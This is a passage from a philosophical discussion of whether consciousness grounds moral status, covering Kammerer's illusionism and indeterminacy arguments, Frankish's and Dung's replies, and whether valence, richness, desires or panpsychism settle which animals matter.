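Kammerer prefers strong illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist and only seems to. Like universalism, it implies that consciousness doesn't separate people from stones, even though the two views seem like opposites. Universalism challenges the claim that all conscious beings have moral status, while strong illusionism challenges the claim that only conscious beings do.

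| Claim about consciousness | Claim about moral status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is conscious | All conscious things have it | Everything has moral status |
| Nothing is conscious | Only conscious things have it | Nothing has moral status |
| For many animals, there is no fact about whether they are conscious | All and only conscious things have it | For those animals, there is no fact about whether they have moral status |

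The second row's conclusion, that nobody matters at all, is monstrous. It is much worse than the conclusion of the reductio from panpsychism in the first row, that a stone matters a little, which is only odd. An illusionist therefore has to find a basis for moral status other than experience, whereas a panpsychist can still say that agony is bad because of how it feels.

Frankish thinks the illusionist can avoid this problem too, because illusionism changes our account of what consciousness is, not whether it matters. Strawson objected that if there are no phenomenal properties, then nobody has ever suffered. Frankish replies that when Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction, he wasn't denying that people had seizures. Illusionists likewise reject only a mistaken view of what pain is. On the version Frankish prefers, the brain monitors our reactions to harm and forms a simplified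 model of them, somewhat as icons on a screen stand for complicated processes in a computer. We then mistake what the model depicts for a simple quality.

Critics answer that illusionists have kept the word "consciousness" but changed its meaning. Strawson makes this complaint about the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a leading defender of views like Frankish's. The comparison with epilepsy doesn't settle this. Anyone can recognise a seizure without having a view about the gods, but the two sides disagree about whether we can say what suffering is without mentioning how it feels.

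Even if Frankish wins that argument, Kammerer thinks his own two arguments apply to whatever real processes we mistake for phenomenal consciousness. The processes in an octopus will resemble ours only in some respects, and introspection misrepresents them. Frankish is more optimistic, and expects illusionism to make ethical decisions easier and to widen the range of beings we care about. This is understandable, because someone who thinks that consciousness just is a large collection of reactions can ask which of them an octopus has, without looking for a further fact about whether it is conscious. But she still has to decide which reactions matter and how much, because illusionism doesn't settle that.

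### Dung's defence

In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* (2024), Dung replies to both of Kammerer's arguments. He defends only "weak" sentientism, the view that consciousness sometimes contributes to moral status or value in its own right, though other things may too.

Dung responds to the argument from indeterminacy by saying that materialists need to accept only moderate indeterminacy, which doesn't weaken the moral role of sentience. As Kammerer (2024) explains the proposal in *Sentientism still under threat*, our concept of consciousness may come with beliefs about what consciousness does, which we needn't have got from introspection. The word "consciousness" then refers to the natural property that best fits those beliefs. Dung adds that one of these beliefs is that consciousness isn't widely indeterminate, so a widely indeterminate property would fit badly.

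The appeal to what consciousness does could favour *F* over *N*, since hardly anyone's ordinary idea of consciousness involves the neocortex. But type-B materialists can't make this appeal, because they agree with dualists that we can conceive of a zombie that does everything we do. The belief about indeterminacy seems to help less. If a crow definitely has *F* and definitely lacks *N*, neither property is indeterminate in its case, and the only open question is which of them we are talking about.

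Dung replies to the argument from justification that materialism gives us no reason to think introspection is unreliable about whether consciousness *matters*. This seems right as far as it goes. Someone who wrongly thinks that his toothache is non-physical may still be right that it's bad. Kammerer had already considered this sort of reply in 2022. He thinks that once we know introspection misleads us about pain's nature, its defenders have to give a positive reason to trust it about pain's value. He also suspects that we know pain is bad through our concept of pain, and that we can't rely on this concept if it describes something that doesn't exist.

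Besides introspection, Dung appeals to our moral judgements. He points out that sentientism explains why we ought to anaesthetise patients, and that of two otherwise similar situations, the one with conscious pain seems much worse. These judgements are useful support, but they aren't fully independent of introspection, because we understand what the patient is spared by thinking of how pain feels to us.

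In his 2024 reply, Kammerer mainly objects that weak sentientism is too weak. He had attacked distinctive sentientism, the claim that consciousness matters more than its closest unconscious counterparts. He points out that men have rights, but sexists are wrong to think that men have special rights that women lack. Similarly, pain could be bad and the aliens' unconscious equivalent just as bad.

Geoffrey Lee is right that experience-based accounts usually make the stronger claim. But giving up that claim would change less than his talk of the "insignificance" of consciousness suggests. If his aliens matter as much as we do, we have more beings to care about, but we still have just as much reason to care about anyone who is in pain.

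### Do valence and richness help?

If panpsychism is true, consciousness is a single property that far too many things have. A panpsychist can respond by adding a condition that electrons don't meet, such as being able to feel pleasure or pain. The difficulty for a materialist is that several properties are candidates for consciousness, and different animals have different ones. Adding a condition helps only if it settles which candidate to choose.

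Valence doesn't settle the question because, as Birch explains, a mind may be able to represent something as good or bad without feeling anything. In an experiment by Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues, larger sums of money motivated people more than smaller ones even when the amounts appeared too briefly for them to notice. The result isn't conclusive, but it suggests that their brains assigned value unconsciously. If valence only means representing value, the octopus has it, but so do simple learning algorithms that most people think feel nothing. If it means that something *feels* good or bad, we still have to ask whether the octopus feels anything, which returns us to *F* and *N*.

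Valence is still useful for ruling out moral status. If nothing is ever good or bad from an entity's own point of view, then on narrow sentientism it has no moral status, whichever property consciousness turns out to be. This would rule out an electron without micro-valence, but it doesn't settle the status of birds, fish and octopuses, because there is already strong evidence that they represent some things as bad.

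The same goes for richness. An octopus may have a rich mental life, but whether it has rich *experience* depends on whether its mental states are experiences. Someone could count mental richness toward moral status whether or not it is felt. That would avoid the indeterminacy, but it comes close to Levy's view that most of our moral status depends on what our minds do.

Kammerer would rather base ethics on desires, at least for animals. On this approach, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop. He thinks we can define wanting by what it does, without relying on introspection, so there is a fact about which animals want things. But he notes that on some views even bacteria value what they sense in a very basic way. He accepts this because he thinks desires come in many degrees of sophistication and the more sophisticated ones matter more. A defender of this approach has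 to say how much a bacterium's desires count, which is much like the panpsychist's problem with electrons.

Panpsychism might appeal to a materialist who wants to avoid indeterminacy. Birch, Kammerer and Geoffrey Lee all exempt it, or at least most versions of it, from their arguments, because it treats experience as a real and basic feature of things that is much as it seems to us. But Birch notes that the problem could return when panpsychists explain how small experiences combine. A panpsychist may be certain that every particle in a crow is conscious and still want to know whether the crow is. If she looks for the physical property that goes with consciousness in human beings, she will find both *F* and *N*. A universalist doesn't have to look for that property, because she already thinks that both the crow and the branch it is sitting on are conscious.
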